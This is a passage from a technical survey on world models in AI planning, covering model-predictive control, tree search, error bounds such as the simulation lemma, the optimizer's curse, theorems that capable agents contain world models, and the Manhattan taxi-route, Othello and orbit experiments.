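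The remedies need information that ordinary records lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any selection of its inputs, run it with different selections, and keep the selection that earns the most reward. In two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. A hospital could hardly experiment on patients in this way. De Haan and colleagues' alternative, asking an expert what to do in chosen situations, did not work in the video games. The copycat method needs no trial runs, but only because its designers already know which cue is misleading. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking.

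Removing the cause of failures from the training data can also work. In a test in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with one background colour. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalanced the dataset, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts.

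### Predict, act and plan again

The most direct way to plan with a world model is to try out many actions in it. *Model-predictive control* does this before every step. Assran and colleagues use it to control a robot arm with V-JEPA 2, given a photograph of the desired result:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into latent states.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random from a bell curve.
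3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow. The score is the distance between that state and the goal's.
4. The planner moves the bell curve towards the best candidates, adjusts its width to their spread, and draws 800 more. It does this for ten rounds.
5. The arm makes the movement at the centre of the final curve, the camera takes a new image, and the procedure starts again.

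This version plans one movement ahead. Its ten rounds of 800 candidates require 8,000 predictions per movement, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. With a video generator as the world model, planning took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. To plan further ahead, each candidate is a sequence of movements, but the arm still makes only the first before planning again. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data.

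Assran and colleagues compared the planner with Octo, an imitation policy pretrained on over a million robot recordings and then trained further on the same collection of robot data as the world model. In two laboratories absent from that collection, the planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, against 15% for Octo. With a box, the figures were 65% and 10%. These gaps are large, even allowing for only 20 attempts per figure. But they ran the comparison themselves and chose the camera position by trying several until one worked well. The results are evidence that this planner outperforms Octo, but they don't show that planning is better than imitation in general.

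Planning again after each step limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because the next plan starts from a real image. The benefit depends on the length of the rollouts. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on 16 simulated robot tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Observing the real result after each step raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts.

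The score in step 3 is a stand-in for the real objective. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a common version, the average squared difference between two latent states. Each state in its experiments has 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers per patch, and all 327,680 numbers count equally, whether they describe the cup or the wall behind it. Scoring by distance can also penalise useful detours. A gripper may have to move away from its final position to grasp an object, which temporarily makes the picture less like the goal.

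### Tree search

A driver who can turn left or right at each of 20 junctions has over a million possible routes, too many to try. Tree search mostly explores the promising ones. Zidan and colleagues name Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses, as the typical procedure.

The search starts from the present state and follows the turns that look best so far, with a bonus for turns it has rarely tried. When it reaches an untried turn, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and a value estimate covers the rewards from the rest of the drive. The search adds this estimate to the predicted rewards, uses the total to update the average for every turn along the path, and starts again from the present state. After a fixed number of passes, the program typically recommends the first turn the search chose most often.

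The value estimate lets the search stop before it reaches the station, but the estimate is also a prediction and can be wrong. The search also needs a manageable number of distinct actions, so it works better for board games and junctions than for the continuous movements of a robot arm.

### Training a policy inside the model

Both methods repeat their search for every decision. The Dreamer systems instead do most of the work in advance by training a policy on the world model's predictions. Each short rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded situation. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and these steps repeat until the rollout ends. A second network learns to estimate the value of the states reached, including rewards beyond the end of the rollout. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with better predicted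 results more probable. After many rollouts, the finished policy recommends an action in a single calculation.

Some systems rely less on the model. Zidan and colleagues describe one, MBPO, which uses the model to generate only short rollouts from recorded states and adds them to real experience.

A policy trained inside a world model can look much like an imitation policy, since both turn a situation directly into an action. But the policy trained in the model contains the results of past planning, so errors in the world model and the reward have shaped its weights, and correcting the model later doesn't fix the policy without retraining. Search at decision time can correct a poor policy, but it uses the same world model, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Zidan and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that search copes better with such situations because it evaluates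 the options afresh.

A system can also combine a policy with a planner. Alrasheed and colleagues had an imitation policy propose eight action sequences and used the world model to choose among them. Success on the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. An untrained model in the same role did worse than the policy alone, so the improvement depended on the trained model's predictions. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the policy's proposals were bad and the model could only choose among them. *World Action Planner* (2026) therefore searches for movements directly, including ones the policy would not propose.

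### Language models that propose and predict

A language model can both propose actions and predict their effects. VLWM, a system that Zidan and colleagues describe, looks at images, infers the goal, and writes a plan in which each action is followed by the change it should cause. In its fast mode, it acts on what it has learned to write next. In its slower mode, it scores the predicted plans and picks the one with the lowest score. Zidan and colleagues report that the slower mode improved its Elo score, a rating from head-to-head comparisons, by 27%, but the percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

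The fast mode is close to imitation, because the model continues the text the way similar texts usually continue. The slower mode is planning. If one network generates both the action and its result, though, it may predict success because success usually follows such an action in its training texts. A written prediction can also omit physical details that matter, such as the exact angle of a grasp.

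Following such predictions can make an agent worse. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents working alone with agents that always followed a world model, on three sets of tasks that require calling the right software function with the right inputs. With the world model, the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, fell from 69% to 23% on one set but rose from 65% to 67% and from 56% to 63% on the other two. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell on all three.

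### Finding out which part failed

Suppose again that the bridge is closed one morning in five. One app picks the route with the lowest expected time but predicts closures with probability 0.1. Another correctly predicts 0.2 but picks the route that is fastest in the most likely case, when the bridge is open. Both apps send every driver over the bridge and lose 1.6 minutes on average. Their trip records look the same, but better closure data would fix only the first app.

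Zhu and colleagues separate the two faults by asking how well the same planner would do with a perfect world model. Any loss that would remain is due to the planner, and the rest of the original loss is due to the model. The first app's entire 1.6-minute loss is due to the model, while the second app's is due to the planner. They also prove that records of the system in use, however many there are, are not always enough to determine this split, even for someone who knows the planner and the learned model exactly. This is because the split can depend on how actions the system never took would have turned out.

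Testing a planner with perfect predictions can show whether its failures come from the world model or from how the planner uses it. Alrasheed and colleagues did this by replacing their learned world model with the simulator in which the robot tasks took place. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions could have gained almost nothing there. The problem was that the planner scored short rollouts by their distance from a remote target. When the researchers instead gave it intermediate targets five steps ahead, success with the learned model rose from 30% to 76%, although those targets came from an expert's solution of the same task. This kind of test requires an exact simulator, which nobody has for a city's traffic or a patient.

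## What theory proves about model error and bad decisions

Small errors in a traffic app's minute-by-minute predictions can add up over a drive, because the planner relies on all of them. If we know a limit on the error at each step, we can calculate a limit on the damage to the whole plan. This limit holds for any system that meets the calculation's assumptions, whatever kind of network the system uses. Checking whether a particular system meets them is usually harder than calculating the limit.

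### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a drive lasts 20 one-minute steps and earns a point for each minute the car keeps moving, so the best possible score is 20. At every step, the world model predicts the next state with an error of at most 0.01. Error here means *total variation*, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. A model that puts the chance of a jam at 10% when it is 11%, and is otherwise right, has an error of 0.01.

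After the first predicted change of state, 19 points remain. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states, its predicted total can be off by at most 1% of those 19 points. The next prediction has 18 points after it, and so on down to one. The errors add up to at most 0.01 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 1.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues, in their September 2026 preprint, give the general formula:

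b(t) = (H − t) · ε_r + ½ · (H − t) · (H − t − 1) · R · ε_p

- b(t) is the most by which the predicted total reward from step t onwards can differ from the true average total
- H is the number of steps in the whole plan, and t is the number already taken
- ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward of a single step
- R is the largest reward that a step can bring
- ε_p is the largest error in the predicted next state, measured by total variation

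At the start of the drive, t is 0. With H = 20, R = 1, ε_p = 0.01 and no error in the rewards, the formula gives ½ × 20 × 19 × 0.01 = 1.9. A reward error of 0.01 per step would add only 0.2, because a misjudged reward doesn't carry over into later steps.

This limit applies to one policy, but a recommendation compares at least two. The model's prediction may be up to 1.9 points too high for the recommended route and up to 1.9 points too low for the other. A predicted advantage therefore guarantees that the recommended route is better only if it exceeds 3.8 points, out of a possible 20. If the model predicts 15 points for the bridge and 12 for the ring road, the bridge may well be better, but a 3-point advantage is too small for the theorem to guarantee it.

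A tighter proof cannot remove this doubling in general. Suppose two routes are worth 1 point and 0 points, the model predicts 0.5 for both, and the planner breaks the tie in favour of the worthless one. Each prediction is off by 0.5, and the regret is 1. For the 20-minute drive, a planner that always picks the plan with the highest predicted total can lose at most 3.8 points on average. If its search misses that plan, it can also lose the difference between the highest predicted total and the predicted total of the plan it picks.

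These results describe the worst case, in which the model is wrong by the full 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction, and each wrong prediction affects every remaining point. Zhu and colleagues construct an example that comes close. In it, the car never stops, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck for the rest of the drive. Over 20 steps, the model's prediction is 1.79 points too low, against a limit of 1.9. In real driving, the total error is smaller because jams clear and errors partly cancel.

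A finer version of the bound partly accounts for recovery. At each step, it multiplies the error by the difference between the best and worst totals that the model predicts from the possible next states. If that difference never exceeds two points, because a driver can always get round a jam, the limit for one policy falls from 1.9 to at most 0.38. The finer version also counts only errors in situations that the policy reaches.

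The guarantee is much weaker for long plans because the required advantage grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With an error limit of 0.01, the required advantage for a 40-minute drive is 15.6 points out of 40. At 101 steps, it is 101 points, the whole scale, so the error limit no longer guarantees anything.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a more practical result for systems that have a reference policy, such as the route a driver normally takes. If a system departs from this policy only when the predicted advantage of another action exceeds the proven limit on the error, its average result is at least as good as the reference policy's, even if it plans again after every step. However, the system also turns down many changes that would have helped. Experiments are needed to show how such rules perform in practice.

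### The simulation lemma

The bound is a recent form of the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which studied how a program can learn to act well while exploring an unknown environment. Kearns and Singh needed to know how accurately the program can judge a policy after trying each action in each state a certain number of times.

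The usual version has no fixed last step. Instead, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1 / (1 − γ), which also serves as a rough measure of how many steps matter. In the notation used above, the lemma limits the error in a policy's value to

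ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_p / (1 − γ)²

The square in the second term has the same effect as the product of H − t and H − t − 1 in the newer formula. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes from it that the loss grows with the square of the horizon and that errors in the reward are less serious than errors in the next state.

For long horizons this version can exceed the largest error that is possible at all. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.02 in the next state, it allows the prediction to be off by 198 points when the largest total is 100. Lobel and Parr found the reason. The standard proof lets the model misplace another 2% of the probability at each step without keeping track of how much it has already misplaced, and the sum eventually passes 100%. They kept track of the part that is still in the right place and obtained a limit of

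1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_r) / (1 − γ · (1 − ε_p))

which is about 66 points in the same example. They also constructed a pair of worlds whose values differ by exactly this much, so nobody can improve the limit under the same assumptions.

Lobel and Parr's limit is the best possible when only the model's largest error is known. A smaller limit can be used when we also know where the errors are or how much harm they can do, as with the traffic jam that a driver can get round. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) is therefore too narrow in concluding that progress must now come from changing what world models learn to minimise.

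Where a model makes errors depends on its training data. The survey includes a second version of the lemma for a model trained on one policy's records and used to judge another policy, with one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the two policies. Suppose the model is perfect wherever the old policy goes and may be completely wrong elsewhere. If the new policy has a 1% chance of departing from the old one at each of 20 steps, the first departure can make the model wrong about every point from that step on, so the prediction can be off by 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1 points. Zhu and colleagues' general formula gives 15.4 for this case, which shows how far a valid bound can overstate the possible error. If the new policy always takes an action missing from the records, the bound covers the whole range of possible scores.

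### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Zhu and colleagues prove with two small examples that developers cannot trust every recommendation based on a world model just because its error was small in one test.

In the first example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49.5%, but the model predicts 50.5% for the second. The model's error is only 0.01, yet it ranks the actions in the wrong order. The same construction works for any error above zero if the two actions are close enough. In the second example, the model correctly predicts the one feature of the next state that success depends on, but always gets another feature wrong, as a traffic model might with the colour of buses. Its error is 1, the largest possible, but its predicted value for every policy is exactly right.

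In the first example, the wrong choice lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point. A planner that picks the option with the highest predicted value can lose at most twice the error in those predictions, because an error can reverse the ranking of two options only if their true values are that close. The loss becomes serious when small errors accumulate over a long plan, or when a system makes the same slightly wrong choice for very many people.

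That reassurance also depends on the rule for choosing actions. Suppose an app sends all drivers on a one-hour detour whenever the predicted chance of a flood is above zero. If the true chance is zero and the model predicts 0.0001, every driver loses an hour. Zhu and colleagues use a rule like this to prove that, without some condition on how the planner responds to predictions, limiting the model's error does not limit the loss, however small the error is.

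The same model can therefore be reliable enough for one choice but not for another. Suppose it predicts success rates of 25%, 26% and 75% for three actions, and the second prediction may be off by two percentage points. That error could reverse the ranking of the first two actions, but it doesn't affect the choice between the first and third.

### Why failures alone don't reveal their cause

Zhu and colleagues use a simple case to prove that a system's own records may not show whether its model or its planner is at fault. A driver can take a bridge, a ring road or a tunnel to catch a train. The bridge is always too slow, the tunnel is always fast enough, and nobody knows whether the ring road is fast enough. A navigation app's model predicts that all three routes are too slow. Its planner compares only the bridge and the ring road, and chooses the bridge when they tie.

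Every driver takes the bridge and misses the train. If the ring road would always have been fast enough, the planner would have chosen it with an accurate model, so the model's error caused the whole loss. If the ring road is always too slow, an accurate model would have changed nothing, and the loss came from the planner's failure to consider the tunnel. The records are the same in both cases, however many drives they cover, because every driver took the bridge and the model's prediction for the bridge was always correct.

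No estimate of the model's share of the loss based on these records can be guaranteed to be off by less than half of the total loss. Guessing which of the two is at fault is no better than tossing a coin. Sending some cars along the ring road would answer both questions.

More such trials are needed when the options are close. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed to tell whether the second action is better or worse grows with the inverse square of the difference. By their formula, keeping the chance of error to 5% in either case takes at least 17 trials when the difference is ten percentage points, and more than 1,650 when it is one.

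### The optimizer's curse

Even if a planner's predictions are right on average, when it compares many actions, the one with the highest estimate is usually worth less than that estimate, because it ranked first partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In one example, three options are equally good, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the three is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of an error. With 10 options the figure is 1.54, and with 100 it is 2.51. If predicted travel times have a typical error of four minutes, then among 100 equally fast routes, the one with the shortest predicted time will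 on average take about ten minutes longer than predicted.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the chosen option is then often the best one. It shrinks much more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to a programming error. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not 0.22 as first printed. When they are two standard deviations apart, the average is 0.21 instead of 0.05, although the choice is then correct 92% of the time.

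Among equally good options, the curse causes disappointment but no regret, because any choice would have been as good. It leads to bad decisions when predictions are much more accurate for some options than for others. This kind of model exploitation can happen without any systematic flaw in the model. Suppose the app's prediction for the usual route is exact, while its predictions for ten untried routes, each a minute slower, have independent errors of typically one minute. The probability that at least one of the ten is predicted to be faster than the usual route is 82%. With a hundred untried routes it is almost 100%, so a more thorough search makes the recommendation worse.

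If the errors were independent, a planner that scores 800 candidate movements of a robot arm, as V-JEPA 2's does, would overrate the one it picks by about 3.2 standard deviations. The real effect is probably smaller, because similar movements lead to similar predictions with much the same errors. The simulation lemma doesn't assume independent errors, and its limit holds for all policies at once, including whichever one a search picks. This is one reason for using the largest error instead of the average.

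Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards its prior expectation, and pulls unreliable estimates further. Suppose that alternative routes save no time on average compared with the usual one, but their true savings have a standard deviation of five minutes. The model predicts a saving of ten minutes for the bridge, with a typical error of ten, and six minutes for the ring road, with a typical error of two. If everything follows a normal distribution, the adjustment multiplies the first figure by 25 / (25 + 100) and the second by 25 / (25 + 4). The savings become 2 and 5.2 minutes, so the recommendation changes from the bridge to the ring road. If both predictions had the same typical error, the adjustment would correct the expected savings but leave the ranking unchanged. The method depends on accurate estimates of the model's errors, which a deep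 network does not automatically provide.

### When good decisions imply a world model

The results so far limit the loss that a given model error can cause. A second group of theorems proves that a system that makes good decisions must contain a model. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is a well-known early attempt. It proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, because a controller that takes the same action in every state could satisfy it.

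In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result about distribution shift. A *causal model* describes which things influence which, and how strongly, so one can predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Correlations, such as the one between the dashboard light and the driver's braking, are not enough to predict this.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn how to adapt. They prove that a doctor or medical AI system that still makes the best decision after every change of this kind must have learned how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other. If the decisions are only nearly the best, the learned model is approximate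 and may lack weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the regret (how far the decisions fall short of the best ones) while the regret is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The proof treats the decision-maker as a black box. It mixes two changes in varying proportions to find the proportion at which the best decision switches. For instance, the mixture could be a ward where some patients have had an infection cured and others have not. Each switching point gives information about the underlying probabilities, and enough of these points determine the whole model.

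The assumptions are demanding:

- the agent makes low-regret decisions after changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such changes
- each variable has a finite number of possible values, and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves
- the agent's decision does not itself change the environment
- the task is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the results and never their average

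The third assumption allows judging a patient's risk but excludes many recommendations, such as prescribing a drug that alters the illness. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to the excluded cases and say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change the environment, and ask about new goals instead of new conditions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the state completely, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

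From the choices of such an agent, one can calculate the probability P of any change of state after any action, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again relies on either-or questions. In simplified form, one asks the agent to achieve either of two outcomes: a certain turn leads into a jam on at most three of ten attempts, or it does so on more than three. An agent that is good at reaching goals picks the likelier outcome. One can then estimate roughly how probable the jam is by replacing three with other numbers and seeing where the agent's choice switches.

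If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.105. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.01, the figure used for the 20-minute drive, the formula requires goals with more than 5,500 subgoals. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's error limit is 0.021, about twice the probability. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events, even though a rare event such as a bridge closure can determine which route is better.

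Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that look only one step ahead: even a perfect one need not contain any information about the probabilities. If such an agent turns left to reach a street in one move, left is at least as likely to work as right, but the chance that left works could be 90% or 2%. They also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents became able to reach longer goals.

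The agents in the two theorems need different knowledge. An agent can reach many goals in one environment without knowing which of two things that occur together causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than with new goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that may choose partly at random and may see only part of the state, as a navigation app does. It also proves the result for agents that can reach a smaller range of goals.

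### Why the theorems don't certify a particular network

Both theorems show that a sufficiently capable agent contains a model, but neither shows that a given network is that capable. Testing this directly would mean trying a large set of long goals, or changes to every variable, and comparing the results with those of the best possible agent. For a city or a hospital ward, nobody knows what the best possible agent would achieve. In some tests of robot policies on new sequences of familiar tasks, success rates fell almost to zero, so those policies are not agents of the kind the theorems describe.

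This also limits the use of the theorems as a safety check. Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract world models from capable agents and use them to examine the agents' plans. But the guarantee of the extracted model's accuracy depends on the agent's competence, which the safety check is supposed to establish. Their experiment suggests that extraction can work with less competent agents, but only in a very small world.

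Even when an agent meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem shows only that its choices contain the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that their result removes a main reason for building agents without world models, which is to avoid learning how the world works. That seems right about the difficulty of learning, but it doesn't mean developers must train a separate predictor, because an agent can acquire the same information while it learns to reach goals.

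The theorems also imply that if the training data cannot distinguish between two causal models, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every change for which the models' predictions differ. In the bridge example, the records fit both the rain model and the school-traffic model, so training a larger network on the same records would not show which is correct.

### Applying the proofs to real systems

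A low training loss does not give a developer the limit on ε_p that the error bounds require. The loss is an average over recorded cases, but the limit must hold in every situation the plan might reach. Total variation is also a poor measure of error for video models. Two predictions that differ slightly in every blade of grass can have a total variation close to 1, and the basic bound then places no limit on how badly the plan performs. Zhu and colleagues give another version that measures the distance between the predicted and true states, but it requires similar states to have similar values. Driving video can violate this requirement, because a red and a green traffic light differ in only a few pixels and that difference can decide whether the car crashes.

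Direct testing can supply a limit in very small worlds. Suppose a world has 16 states, four actions, plans of 20 steps and known rewards, and the model is perfect. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, about 393,000 fresh trials of every action in every state, or 25 million in total, are enough to certify a predicted advantage of 3.8 points with 95% confidence, though a better test might need fewer. The same trials then cover every later comparison in that world. But a city's traffic has far more than 16 states, and nobody can return the whole city to a chosen state to try an action again.

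The results also assume that the world stays the same or changes by a known amount. If the true probabilities may have drifted by up to 0.01 since the test, adding 0.01 to the error limit accounts for the drift. On the morning of the city marathon, nobody knows how much the probabilities have changed, so the limit can't be corrected this way.

Counterexamples are easier to apply than bounds. A single invented world where a model with low prediction error gives bad recommendations is enough to refute the claim that low error always leads to good ones. But it doesn't show how often real models fail this way. Finding that out takes experiments and measurements.

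## Experiments on whether networks learn the true rules

Researchers can check what a network has learned by using a system whose rules they already know, such as a street map, a board game or Newton's law of gravity. They generate many records from that system, train the network to predict the next step, and compare its behaviour with the rules. They can't do this for a hospital, because nobody has a complete list of the rules by which patients get better or worse. But if a network can predict taxi trips almost perfectly without learning the street map, good predictions about patients are weak evidence that a network has learned how illness works.

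### Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions. They started from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. A program generated routes between such points, and the networks received each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east, north, north". They never received the map. There were three training sets:

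- *shortest paths*, with 2.9 million routes
- *noisy shortest paths*, with 31 million routes that are shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic
- *random walks*, with 91 million routes that wander along legal streets

The networks did very well on ordinary trips. They produced fully legal routes 96% to 99% of the time for start and destination pairs that were not in the training data. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also used a *probe*, a simple function trained separately to read a fact from a network's internal numbers, which identified the car's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

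### Why a legal next move proves little

A variant of Connect-4 shows how a program can predict legal moves without tracking the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that they can't use a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores all earlier moves and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns fill up only near the end.

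Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has learned the rules if, after every possible legal sequence of moves, it allows all the legal next moves and no others. But a network that does this almost perfectly can still be very far from the rules, as the Connect-4 program is, because two positions can allow the same moves for several turns and differ only later. The two tests that Vafa and colleagues propose therefore compare longer sequences.

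The *compression test* checks whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. If two drivers reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, any legal continuation for one is legal for the other. The network generates 30 complete continuations after the first route, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%. The pair of routes passes only if the network also gives every one of those turns a probability above 1% after the second route.

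The *distinction test* compares two situations by finding sequences of turns that are legal in one but not in the other. The network's predictions imply certain differences between the situations, and precision is the share of these that exist on the real map. Recall is the share of the real differences that the predictions reflect.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
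| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Legal trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Legal trips, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Legal trips, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Legal trips, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

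The compression test is strict. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure, although the difference would rarely affect a driver. Some of the low scores could come from such cases, but later work links low scores to real mistakes. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) kept the two routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away. The compression score fell from 98% to 17%, and illegal moves became more frequent. The correct intersection could still be read from the network after both routes in 99.8% of cases, so the network probably had the car's position right at the start of the continuation and lost track of it later.

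### The map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Their program placed the 4,580 intersections at their true locations and used real streets wherever a generated route allowed, inventing a street only when the route made no sense without one. The map for the random-walk network contained many invented streets. Some passed over other streets like flyovers, and some pointed east although they were labelled north-west.

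To test whether a few slips in otherwise correct directions could produce such a map, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just scattered slips. How bad a map looks also depends on the program that drew it, which makes the detour test better evidence.

In that test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and the network had to continue from there, with the destination always still reachable. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes are about 40 steps long, and at that length roughly two-thirds of trips would have no replaced turns. The network therefore seems to have failed on nearly every trip that had at least one.

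The random-walk network was far more robust, completing 97% of trips even when half the turns were replaced. The MIT news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* therefore overstates the result when it reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. It also quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy to 67%, but the experiment replaced 1% of the turns and closed no streets.

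The networks probably differed because shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a network trained on them has no examples of recovering from one. The robots had a similar problem when misaligned grasps led to views that were missing from every demonstration. But the random-walk network also had about 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path network, and 1.5 billion weights instead of 89 million, which could also explain the difference. However, the network trained on noisy shortest paths also had 1.5 billion weights, and 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path network, yet did no better than it, so the kind of route in the data seems to matter more than the amount.

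The training task also affects compression scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 71% on the random walks for a network that also learns to predict its own next latent state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several turns at once improves compression for shortest paths.

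### Othello from champions and from random play

The earlier Othello experiment, in which changing the board represented inside a network also changed its moves, was more encouraging. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two networks from that work, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

The synthetic-game and championship networks performed similarly on the older tests, which checked whether the next move was legal and whether the board could be read from the network. On the new tests, the synthetic-game network scored 98% on compression, 99% on distinction precision and 100% on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0%, 65% and 27%. When a program replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the synthetic-game network still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with only 5% for the championship network.

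Championship players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a network trained on their games has little information for telling the two apart. This doesn't hurt its predictions of champions' moves, but it is a handicap when the network has to continue a game after a legal but bad move.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating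 each planet's last position.

Then they *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they continued its training on a small dataset for a new task. The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, with m₁ and m₂ for the masses of the sun and the planet and r for the distance between them, this force is proportional to

m₁ · m₂ / r²

The fine-tuned network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers gave its predictions for five different samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same program on predictions from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

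The five formulas show that the network's predictions did not follow the correct law of gravity. The network may not contain five laws of its own, though, because a search program returns some formula even if the predictions follow no simple rule.

A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no network could work out m₂ from the positions. To keep the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to predict the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the movements, and it failed too.

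### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might handle others better. The researchers therefore designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way and not another. For Othello, the test works as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples, each consisting of a sequence of moves and the label of the resulting board.
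3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 different random labellings.

Each board's label is random, so no prediction for a new board is right or wrong. But if the network relies on the board, it should always predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often predict different labels for sequences that lead to different boards. For the orbits, where the labels are simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities, the network often made different predictions for systems in nearly the same state and similar predictions for systems in very different states.

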